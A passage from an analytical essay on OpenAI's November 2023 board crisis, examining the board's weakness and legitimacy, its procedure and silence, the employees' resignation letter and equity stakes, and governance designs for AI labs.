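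Companies outside AI also offer some contrary evidence. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, 2025) studies businesses that nonprofits control, such as the chocolate maker Hershey. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Hwang and Lund describe "prolonged economic success". This counters the expectation that such firms will be badly run, but it does not show that they kept to their missions. Their current example of nonprofit power is that Hershey's main owner turned down an offer from the food company Mondelez. According to the Reuters headline they cite, it did so because the price was too low, a reason any owner might have. Refusing an offer is also much easier than replacing a chief executive, because it needs nobody's cooperation. And if Hershey's managers walked out, they would have to leave the factories and the brand behind.

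### Could a better-prepared board have held?

The main objection to the weak-board reading is that the directors never tried to use their power competently. They gave no examples to support their decision, warned Microsoft only minutes ahead and chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back. A board that had published its reasons and had a willing successor ready might have kept Microsoft's support, and fewer of the staff would then have had somewhere to go together. Menter raised a similar point when she asked whether directors with better public relations skills would have succeeded.

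The directors would have found both steps hard. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand, and publishing its examples would have exposed Murati, who was by then negotiating for Altman's return. Searching for a successor could have alerted Altman. A deeper objection is that a board that must first convince its cloud supplier needs that supplier's permission in practice, whatever its charter allows. But every board needs some cooperation after it dismisses a popular leader, and OpenAI's differed in needing an unusual amount from unusually few people.

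Only evidence on which the two explanations disagree can separate them, and there are a few places to look:

- **What the directors said in private that weekend.** If they showed Nadella and the senior executives the substance of the memo, and these people still demanded Altman, then better explanations would not have saved the board. What is public points the other way, since Lightcap's memo to staff blamed only a breakdown in communication.
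- **What happened once the reasons came out.** Toner gave details in 2024, and former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, as Fortune reported. He was still chief executive. This favours the weak-board reading a little, but by then a new board had backed him and a return to the fight would have cost everyone more.
- **How a board with open reasons fares.** Ben & Jerry's directors announced in 2021 that the company would stop selling in Israel and said why. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights. Explanation did not help, although those directors lacked the full legal control that OpenAI's had.
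- **A decision that costs money but removes nobody.** If a lab's board blocked a profitable release for stated safety reasons and its suppliers and staff forced it to back down, loyalty to a leader could not be the cause. That would be the cleanest evidence for the weak-board reading.

On present evidence, the board lost support so quickly because of its own mistakes, and could not recover because of OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Directors elsewhere who mishandle a dismissal may face angry staff, but they rarely face a supplier that owns the computers, has a licence to the product and is offering every employee a job.

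### Designs that follow from the weak-board reading

People who think the board was too weak will want to strengthen it against those who defeated it. Tallarita's first lesson was that a company serious about its social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives.

Entrenched voting rights are the most familiar tool for protecting a mission. Hart and Zingales list several options for founders, including shares with extra votes, a board that chooses its own successors and a charitable foundation that holds a large block of shares. They are doubtful about permanent control of a commercial company, because it also protects incompetent managers. OpenAI's experience gives another reason for doubt. Its board was already as entrenched as a board can be, so more votes would have changed nothing in November 2023. Extra votes matter more against slow drift, or after a company goes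 public and outsiders can buy influence. Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson. They fear that directors who answer to nobody will do too much, and prefer a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove a mission's guardians.

Limits on any one supplier's power address the 2023 problem more directly. A lab could train its models with at least two cloud companies, refuse to let any of them own a large stake, and require long notice before a supplier ends its service. Its licences could also lapse if the licensee hires large numbers of the lab's staff at once. These measures cost money. Microsoft supplied its computing credits in return for a share of the profits, whereas a supplier with no stake would probably have wanted cash. A second supplier is also less of a safeguard if it owns shares in the lab, as Google and Amazon both do in Anthropic.

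The Harvard chapter considers ways to change what the superstakeholders want. Employees could receive more or fewer shares depending on whether the company meets safety goals, typically over three years. The chapter concedes that safety is hard to measure, that a board that has already drifted could manipulate the scores, and that some harms would appear long after the shares had been paid out. It also considers unusual kinds of debt, which would let a lab pay staff and suppliers in cash. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces existing owners' stakes. However, few investors rich enough to fund an AI lab would buy such debt.

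Directors also need sources of information that the chief executive does not control. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Tallarita suggests outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and directors who commit much more time than usual. A committee that receives only management's reports would have the same problem as the old board, so it would need its own staff, access to internal safety records and a protected way for employees to reach it. With these, the directors of 2023 could have checked Sutskever's claim about the GPT-4 Turbo safety review against the records before they voted, and would have had stronger evidence to show Microsoft afterwards.

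## Did the board act without legitimacy or explanation?

Strengthening the board would not satisfy critics who thought four directors already had too much power in November 2023. People who question the board's legitimacy often run together three complaints: the board answered to nobody, it followed a poor procedure, and it never explained itself. Each could be true without the others. For example, a self-appointed board could have heard Altman out and published its reasons for dismissing him.

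### Who the directors answered to

OpenAI's directors were supposed to act for humanity, but the public could not choose or remove them. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, called it "surprisingly unclear" who had the power to decide on future board seats, although under the bylaws the directors elected one another. The article's more fundamental objection is that no six people have the range of views, competence and experience to decide for everyone how fast a technology like AI should develop. It would leave such decisions to whole industries, governments or international bodies.

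Chance also helped decide who held the majority. Sutskever said in his deposition that removing Altman was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 brought that about. Nobody had chosen the four directors in the majority as the right people to judge the chief executive. But Altman and Brockman were also on the board, so they share the blame for the empty seats.

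INSEAD Knowledge partly excuses the outside directors, arguing that they signed up to oversee a simple charity and ended up with one that controlled a business. This cannot be true of Toner, who, according to Fortune (2023), joined in 2021, two years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

Foley & Lardner asked whose interests the directors should have considered, and doubted, without citing legal authority, that the law lets a board serve "all of humanity" to the exclusion of investors and employees. Fried and Reiter, who found no legal duty to protect the investors, make the stronger argument, because the investors had agreed in writing that the mission came first.

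The complaint about accountability is sound, but it applies to much more than the dismissal. The same unelected directors agreed to take Altman back and elected Taylor and Summers, and few of the people who had objected to their power objected to those uses of it. The directors did have some legal accountability, since a state attorney general can take a charity's directors to court for betraying its purpose. But a lawsuit is slow and would have been little help to anyone who wanted a say the weekend after the dismissal.

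### How they carried it out

The bylaws did not entitle Altman to a warning or a hearing. Critics of the procedure argue that the directors owed him one anyway, and that they would have made a better decision if they had listened to him.

The WilmerHale review largely supports these critics. According to the summary that OpenAI published, it found that the directors acted without a full inquiry, a hearing or advance notice to key stakeholders. In March 2024 Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the board acted in good faith, as O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press, but the phrase does not appear in the published summary. In law, directors act in good faith when they honestly believe they are serving the organisation, even if they do so carelessly. Taylor's remark is fairly credible, because he had no obvious reason to flatter the people who had fired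 the chief executive he now supported.

WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". This weakens the popular view that the directors knowingly risked the company for the sake of its mission. Sutskever attributed to Toner a remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but the remark came after the dismissal. He said he disagreed with her at the time, although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

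The directors could have checked more than they did. Sutskever's memo described meetings between Murati and Altman that Diane Yoon, another OpenAI employee, had attended. Sutskever never spoke to Yoon, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about contacting her or the other people the memo named. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He also wrote the memo and then signed the dismissal, although bodies that discipline people usually separate the accuser from the judge.

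Foley & Lardner relates these lapses to the duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves reasonably before they decide. Delaware courts apply much the same standard to nonprofit directors as to directors of ordinary companies, and look favourably on boards that consult independent advisers extensively. The firm suspected that any consultation at OpenAI had been "cursory at best". Toner later said that the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their legal team. It is unknown whether anyone advised them on staff, investors or the press.

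The directors had raised at least one of their grievances before firing Altman. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. If she is right, Altman knew that the board was unhappy, but he may not have known that his job was at risk.

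### What they told people

The announcement of 17 November may have been accurate, as WilmerHale found, but it gave no examples, so readers could not judge whether it was. The board also claimed in the announcement to have followed a "deliberative review process". This may have meant the several weeks of intensive discussion among the directors that Toner recalled, but most readers would have taken it to mean an investigation, and there had not been a full one.

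Microsoft learned little more than the public did. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a press report on the trial, reports that Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, and that he described the dismissal as "amateur city". Nadella had backed Altman's return and had a large investment to defend, but his complaint is consistent with the rest of the record.

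The timing made the silence worse. Companies often release bad news on a Friday, hoping fewer people will notice, but Foley & Lardner points out that this Friday came at a slow time for news, just before a holiday week, so OpenAI dominated the headlines for days. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the timing also kept employees from having conversations that might have reassured them. The board had no communication plan and left Altman's supporters to explain the events on social media.

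Toner spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, but said only that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and that the issue was trust. She gave no details until May 2024, six months after the employees had sided with Altman.

### Three chief executives in three days

Succession planning is an ordinary duty of a board, and the old board did it badly. IMD, a Swiss business school, said the whole affair had "an air of desperate amateurishness". Murati was a sensible first choice on paper, since she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but the directors evidently had no firm commitment from her. Shear, her replacement, promised an inquiry, which suggests he did not think the board had made its case.

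The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive of OpenAI. Toner confirmed this at the trial and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. Sutskever thought the contact took place on Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November and was sure it was not on the Monday, which would make it earlier than press timelines suggest. He remembered a call with Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela, and at least one other person from Anthropic. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". It also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

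Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that both companies' agreements with investors stood in the way. One may have been the merger veto in Microsoft's 2019 deal, which Amodei had complained about, if it was still in force.

Witnesses disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. Toner replied on social media that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Her trial testimony is consistent with this, since a director can think an option is worth discussing and still oppose it.

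The episode strengthens the complaint about accountability, because four directors discussed over a weekend whether to put OpenAI under the management of Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI's lawyer brought out the personal ties in Sutskever's deposition: Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, is married to Daniela Amodei, and Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Karnofsky. Foley & Lardner, writing before the deposition, saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally, and none has come out since. But outsiders could hardly be expected to take that on trust. The Charter's "merge and assist" clause is also a weak defence, since nothing suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was closer to AGI.

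### The directors' defence

Toner's main reason for secrecy, according to the transcript in Transformer, was that Altman would have blocked the vote, and Sutskever gave the same reason. The fear is plausible because the four directors needed every one of their votes, and Sutskever had recently sided with Altman about Toner's departure. Altman's conduct also gives it some support, since in March 2024 he apologised for not handling a dispute with a former director, probably Toner, "with more grace and care".

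The argument justifies secrecy only until the directors had signed, because Altman and Brockman were then off the board and could not vote. The remaining directors could have suspended Altman on full pay, hired a law firm to check the memo and heard his answer before making a final decision. His supporters might have revolted anyway, but asking staff to wait for findings is easier to defend than asking them to accept a verdict. According to Lopatto, Altman testified that he told the directors on the call that an announcement by blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they replied that it was too late to stop. If so, the directors had set that deadline themselves.

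If a board may refuse to hear a chief executive because he is persuasive, the same defence would let it refuse to hear any capable chief executive, since capable ones are generally persuasive.

The law limited what the directors could say, but it does not seem to fully explain why they said so little. Toner said in 2024 that she could not share all her examples. She did not say why, but directors have to keep a company's confidences, and a public accusation of lying risks a lawsuit, especially when much of the evidence is second-hand. She also described the pressure on her to reinstate Altman as an "intimidation tactic" by the company. Still, it is hard to see why she could give the ChatGPT and Startup Fund examples in May 2024 but not in November 2023. Limits on public statements also would not have prevented the board from confidentially briefing Nadella and the senior executives, who had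 more influence over the outcome than the public did.

The best reason for withholding the screenshots was to protect the staff who complained, since the screenshots would probably have identified Murati to anyone on the executive team. According to Toner, the two executives who came to the board in October 2023 had not felt able to speak earlier, and employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics. But the board could have disclosed the ChatGPT and Startup Fund examples without relying on staff as witnesses. Sutskever, a director who wrote the memo, could also have described his own experience without exposing anyone else. He testified that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

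Taken on their merits, the replies defend the secrecy before the vote fairly well and the silence after it rather badly.

### What lawyers and management scholars concluded

Lawyers who wrote about the episode often criticised the board's performance more than its authority. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson wrote in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a chief executive is the board's delegate, and that serious doubts about his candour can be grounds for termination however valuable he is. They were more critical of the reversal. They argued that a board should have the courage to change its mind when its information proves wrong, but that one that gives way mainly to outside pressure will almost always lose credibility. By that standard, the directors' worst decision may have been agreeing on 21 November to reinstate Altman, since no new facts about him had come out by then.

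The three also inferred that several groups around OpenAI had not understood how much authority the nonprofit's board had. Investors and employees had signed documents describing that authority, but its use could still shock them because nobody had seen the board exercise it. Pozner allowed that the directors may have made the right decision but defeated their own purpose by executing it poorly.

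Foley & Lardner went further in Altman's favour. It asked whether the directors should have let the money he had raised and the employee share sale he had arranged outweigh whatever harm they thought he was doing to the mission, and said that with hindsight the answer seemed to be "a resounding yes". Altman's return does show that the directors misjudged who would support him, but it cannot show that a charity's directors ought to have valued fundraising above honesty.

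The INSEAD article blames the founders more than the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had drifted apart, and the article argues that a board should never have to choose between divided founders but should make them reunite or leave the board. That is sensible advice for an ordinary start-up, but it is little help when the dispute is over whether one founder tells the directors the truth.

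### Making a board answerable

The most common recommendation is to appoint more experienced directors. Six directors made a small board for a company that investors were about to value at $86bn, which Foley & Lardner notes would put it among the 200 largest public companies. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards in Silicon Valley, told MacLellan that larger boards with varied experience cope better with big partners, staff problems and conflicts of interest. But D'Angelo ran a company and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, so business experience alone was evidently not enough. Directors with long corporate careers may also be inclined to side with investors, which the nonprofit structure was meant to prevent. A lab could look for experience in running charities, regulators or hospitals as well.

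Due process is easier to provide, and a board can write the rules before it has anyone to dismiss. They could send serious complaints to an outside investigator, bar accusers from voting, and let the board suspend the chief executive while he prepares his answer. They should also name an emergency successor. Any large company needs one in case its chief executive falls ill, so the directors could choose one openly without arousing suspicion. If OpenAI's board had done this in early 2023, it could have found out then whether Murati would serve.

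A board could also prepare for disclosure by committing to publish a summary of its reasons within a few weeks of any dismissal, and to brief major partners and senior staff in confidence before publication. Complainants would then know in advance what might become public. But a departing chief executive could use the summary in court, so directors might make it as bland as the statement of 17 November.

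Of these designs, only outside appointment or removal deals with accountability, and it is the hardest to get right. INSEAD Knowledge would have given OpenAI's business its own mission and its own board, sharing some directors with the charity. Its model is the German engineering group Bosch, where the Robert Bosch Foundation is funded by dividends from its shares while a separate trust holds the voting rights. Such a split would have let people who understood Microsoft decide on the chief executive. It would not settle who chooses the trustees, and a trust whose members pick their own successors is as unaccountable as the old OpenAI board.

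Any other body that chose the directors would have its own interests. Investors would care about their returns, employees about their shares, and politicians about the next election. Giving an outside body the power to remove directors is less dangerous than letting it appoint them, because it could not install a friendly majority. The power would work best if the body could use it only after the directors had published their reasons. The directors could then still act quickly against a chief executive, but would have to defend the decision within weeks.

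## Did the employees' threat to resign check the board or protect their shares?

OpenAI's bylaws gave its employees no say over the board, and nobody had planned for them to act as a check on it. In November 2023 they forced most of its members out within two days with an open letter threatening to resign. People who thought the directors answered to nobody might welcome this as rough accountability. But the employees also had a lot of money at stake. If they acted mainly to protect it, labs that pay in equity have given their staff a reason to overrule any board that puts the company's valuation at risk.

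### The letter

The letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November, hours after the board appointed Emmett Shear instead of bringing Altman back. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

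In much of the letter, the signers complained about process. They wrote that executives had worked "around the clock" to reach an agreement with the directors, who then replaced Murati within two days of their original decision (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They also accused the board of failing to provide evidence against Altman (Fortune, 2023).

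More than 500 people had signed when Fortune wrote about the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) followed the count from 650 to 730 through employees' social media posts. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, while other reports give 738 or 745. The usual figure, 745, would mean that only 25 people did not sign, though Associated Press (2023) could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

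The letter had no legal force, and nobody resigned by signing it. It worked because the employees and their knowledge were most of what the OpenAI nonprofit's board controlled, since Microsoft owned the data centres and had a licence to the existing models. If the employees left, the directors would still run OpenAI, but very little of the company would remain.

### Why the threat worked

An employee was better off staying if most colleagues stayed, because OpenAI would still be a leading lab, but not if most of them left and it became a shell. Each employee therefore had to guess what several hundred others would do, and the growing list of signatures let them all see what the others were choosing at the same time.

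The employees also had somewhere to go, because Microsoft quickly prepared to hire them, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents filed in Musk's lawsuit. On the evening of Saturday 18 November, Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said the company had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25bn, enough to match their pay and their unvested equity, which they had been promised but had not yet worked long enough to earn.

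Divided among 770 people, the $25bn estimate is about $32m each, far more than a typical package, so either a few senior people accounted for most of it or it covered other things too. Nadella said that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. He had reason to worry, because Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had made a standing offer to match any OpenAI employee's pay (Fortune, 2023).

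The dismissal also came a few weeks before many employees expected a large payment. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for up to $1bn of stock at a valuation of $86bn, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark). The offer was due to end at the beginning of December, and no money had changed hands. Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected no sale, or a lower price. The sale's prospects improved that night as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

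Most employees, including Murati, had already publicly declared support for Altman and Brockman on Saturday night, in what SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* called "the night of a hundred hearts". According to the *New Yorker* investigation, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, helped Altman plan his return. Tasha McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

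Many signers did not want to work at Microsoft. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Some doubted that Microsoft would keep its promise on pay, which was only verbal. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) reported that Microsoft's own workers, after a year of layoffs, were furious about the offer.

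The directors could not tell how much of the employees' threat to resign was a bluff, and they risked losing the whole company if they guessed wrong. Altman, Brockman and three senior researchers were already gone. Sutskever testified that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

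The employees threatened to resign, but they did not use the threat to negotiate. On Tuesday, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella, Smith and Kevin Scott of Microsoft about who should sit on the new board. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. The court filings black out the names of rejected candidates. Smith thought Larry Summers was too "mercurial" to be given a say over Altman's future, but Altman replied that he would accept him anyway. The employees' letter had asked for Taylor and Hurd to be appointed and for every old director to leave. Taylor joined, Hurd did not, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had more influence over the board's membership that day than the 745 people who had signed the letter.

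### What one employee stood to lose

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These units are claims on a portion of the company's future profits, up to a cap. Sacra's market research report *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* explains that the units rise in value when new investors buy in at a higher valuation. OpenAI's equity had no public market, so employees depended on tender offers to sell their units for cash. Sacra concludes that Altman's ability to raise money at rising valuations was in effect part of employees' pay.

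Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of the Business Insider report, gives a typical package as a base salary of $300,000 and equity worth $2m over four years. Suppose OpenAI granted an engineer $2m of units when investors valued the company at $29bn, and half had vested by November 2023. If the units' value changes in proportion to the company's valuation, then at $86bn the grant would be worth $2m × 86/29, or about $5.93m, of which about $2.97m would have vested.

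| Outcome | Vested units | Unvested units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the valuation stays at $86bn | $2.97m | $2.97m | $5.93m |
| OpenAI survives without him and falls back to $29bn | $1.00m | $1.00m | $2.00m |
| OpenAI collapses and Microsoft replaces the unvested part | $0 | $2.97m | $2.97m |
| OpenAI collapses and nobody replaces anything | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The engineer in the example is much better off if Altman returns. If he does not, moving to Microsoft is better than staying at a weakened OpenAI, provided that Microsoft honors its offer. The threat could therefore be credible even though hardly anyone wanted to carry it out. The offer that GeekWire describes covered unvested equity, but no public evidence suggests that it covered vested units, which in the example are worth about ten years of base salary.

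The engineer could not have turned all of this into cash in December. The tender was capped at around $1bn, or an average of $1.3m for each of the 770 employees even if no former employees or outside investors sold. The example also leaves out tax and the profit cap. A researcher who joined in 2019 would have had far more at stake than someone hired in 2023.

### Why they signed

Some signers were loyal to Altman, and many more were angry with the board. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that the company was united and that this was "not a civil war". The letter's complaints about the board's silence show this anger. A commenter from the finance industry in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion among outsiders, thought any employee would ask, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?"

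Several signers who have explained themselves wanted to save the company despite their doubts about Altman. Murati, who had complained about him, testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to put safety first. Someone who looks only at who benefited could easily miss this motive, which is neither loyalty to Altman nor greed.

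There is direct evidence that money influenced the employees. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted solely out of financial interest. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a former employee who had signed the letter and called this "a blatant lie". "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the former employee said, and described many conversations, on Slack and elsewhere, about what Altman's dismissal would do to the tender offer. Another employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam confirmed that his equity was worth more than $10m, The American Bazaar (2026) reported, though it would have been worth less in 2023.

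OpenAI's lawyers were answering an exaggerated version of the charge, since employees probably had more than one reason to sign the letter. The same former employee said that many colleagues did not trust Altman but "thought the option was signing the letter or the company dying".

Toner put more weight on fear. According to Gizmodo and Transformer, she said employees heard that the only options were Altman's return or OpenAI's destruction, and that they were "really afraid" of going against him. She has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it means the staff did not really reject her. But a commenter on *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* also claimed to know "a bunch of people" who signed under overwhelming pressure without fully supporting the letter, and guessed that they were a minority. The list was open to colleagues, so they could see who had not signed. Some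 outsiders online compared the letter to petitions in communist Czechoslovakia that people were afraid not to sign.

Fear of Altman explains the later signatures better than the early ones. On Monday morning he had a job at Microsoft, and the board had just refused to take him back. According to ThePrint, Toner said that employees began to fear retaliation once his return looked likely. By the time 700 people had signed, the few who hadn't could reasonably expect him to be their boss again, at either OpenAI or Microsoft.

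About 97% of the staff signed the letter, whatever their motives, so the signatures are not evidence of which motive mattered most. Later events are slightly more informative. The letter demanded evidence against Altman, but no comparable letter demanded the full WilmerHale review when OpenAI published only a short summary of it in March 2024. By then Altman was back and the share sale had gone through. Most employees probably wanted to stop OpenAI from collapsing, and the money probably made them act quickly and with little curiosity about whether the board had a point.

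The letter checked the board's power by stopping the directors from acting, but it was a poor check on whether they were right. The signers asked for Altman's reinstatement without having seen Sutskever's memo or waiting to learn what was in it.

### What staff pressure has changed since

The employees' power in 2023 depended on their ability to leave together. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. In two cases Vox reviewed, they had seven days to decide, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox also reported that company documents Altman signed in April 2023 allowed OpenAI to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

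These clauses were therefore already in force when the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Employees who left could have found that OpenAI controlled whether they could ever sell their vested units. There is no sign that many signers knew this in 2023, so it probably does not explain why they signed. But the clauses gave the company a hold over its staff that Altman could use once he returned.

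Altman wrote that he had not known about the clauses and was "genuinely embarrassed". OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. This is the clearest case since 2023 of pressure from employees changing a decision, and very few of them were needed. Some had refused to sign, and others had leaked documents to a journalist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which is good evidence that he was not protesting for financial gain.

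In June 2024, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter, "A Right to Warn," asking AI companies to be more transparent and not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns, according to Business Insider. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was pessimistic about the letter's prospects, arguing that technology companies set up teams to study harms, lose interest, and respond to protests from idealistic employees by dissolving the teams and declaring their work everyone's responsibility. The signers did not threaten to leave as a group, and no lab is known to have reversed a decision about a model because of the letter. Legislators, however, have since passed laws protecting whistleblowers at AI labs, in line with the letter's main demand.

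OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams roughly fits Platformer's description. The company disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, soon after Sutskever left in May 2024. It dissolved Campbell's team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, at the end of that year. Campbell testified that about half of her colleagues left the company instead of taking other jobs there. Those who left arguably cared more about the mission than most of the 745 signers, but their departure changed nothing because OpenAI had already decided it could do without their work.

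In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, opposing the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Other former employees signed an open letter, Not For Private Gain, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. According to Fortune, an OpenAI spokesperson said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and the letter's organisers replied that none of its ex-OpenAI signers did. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

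The former employees deserve some of the credit because they explained publicly what the nonprofit's control was for and why they had relied on it when they took their jobs. But they had already left, so they could not threaten to resign. The attorneys general's power to block the restructuring probably mattered more. It is also unclear how much changed. SoftBank, which had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring, said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed".

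Employees have also tried to influence companies other than their own. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its contract dispute with the US military. Unlike the signers of the 2023 letter, they could not expect to raise the value of their own equity. The letter did not save the contract. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Like the earlier letters, it can constrain a lab only as far as its signers are willing to act when the lab refuses.

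Mass departures at other labs have had larger effects, but have rarely changed a particular decision. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab Inflection, along with most of Inflection's staff, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. This suggests that Microsoft could have carried out its offer to hire OpenAI's employees. Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, later lost co-founders to larger rivals. These employees were not asking for anything, so their employers could not keep them by changing course. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its direction, but they started a competitor, and OpenAI carried on as before.

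### When staff pressure serves a mission

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could leave, and loyalty makes people complain for longer before they go. OpenAI's staff combined exit and voice very effectively in 2023 by threatening to resign. The safety researchers of 2024 could only leave, while the former employees of 2025 had already left and could only complain.

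Under this theory, the threat may or may not serve the organisation's purpose, depending on what the employees want and know. One useful sign is whether they gain or lose money if they get their way. Kokotajlo lost money by protesting, whereas the signers of November 2023 gained, and would have gained whether or not Altman had lied to the board.

It also matters whether the employees know the facts in dispute. They can judge better than any outside director whether a safety test took place, but they know less about what the chief executive told the board in private. If the people who ran a test walked out because managers had ignored its results, that would be much stronger evidence than a letter from the entire company about its leader's dismissal.

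Employees also need to be able to disagree without their colleagues or managers seeing. A secret ballot run by an outside firm would have shown how many of the 745 really wanted Altman back, although the board would have had to arrange it in advance. The vote might still have gone heavily his way, but the directors could then have told whether employees supported him or were afraid of him.

Where employees can go matters just as much. Campbell cared about safety, but the only place that had offered to take everyone was Microsoft, which had no safety mission, so its offer gave her a reason to support Altman. If a nonprofit lab or a university had been able to take in OpenAI's safety staff and give them the computing power they needed, some of them might have refused to sign. Nobody can currently offer that on the scale that Microsoft could.

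Staff pressure will tend to protect the company's valuation when a share sale is close, when pay depends on the leader in question, and when a richer employer has promised to compensate everyone for what they would lose. All three conditions held in November 2023. A lab could change some of them by paying more in cash and by giving employees a formal vote on specific questions as an alternative to threatening to quit. Anthropic's Class E shares, which give employees other than the co-founders votes on limited matters but no economic rights, are a step toward such a vote.

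### What tradable shares change

Some people in the online discussion wondered why OpenAI's directors had not waited a few weeks until the tender offer closed. Others replied that the directors' majority was too thin to wait safely. Both points are reasonable. Employees of a private company can sell their shares only on dates that the company and its investors arrange, so a board that acts just before one of those dates puts a great deal of its employees' money at risk at once.

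Once a lab's shares trade on a stock exchange, this problem mostly goes away. Employees can sell vested shares on any trading day, except around financial results, when companies usually stop insiders from trading. The engineer in the example could have sold the units as they vested and had $2.97m in the bank before the board acted. Microsoft's offer would then have covered the rest, so leaving would have cost the engineer nothing. An employee in that position is freer to quit over a safety decision, and equally free to quit because the board has dismissed a popular chief executive.

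They also weaken the company's hold on former employees. OpenAI could threaten to keep them out of share sales because it decided who took part. That would be much harder if their shares were in ordinary brokerage accounts.

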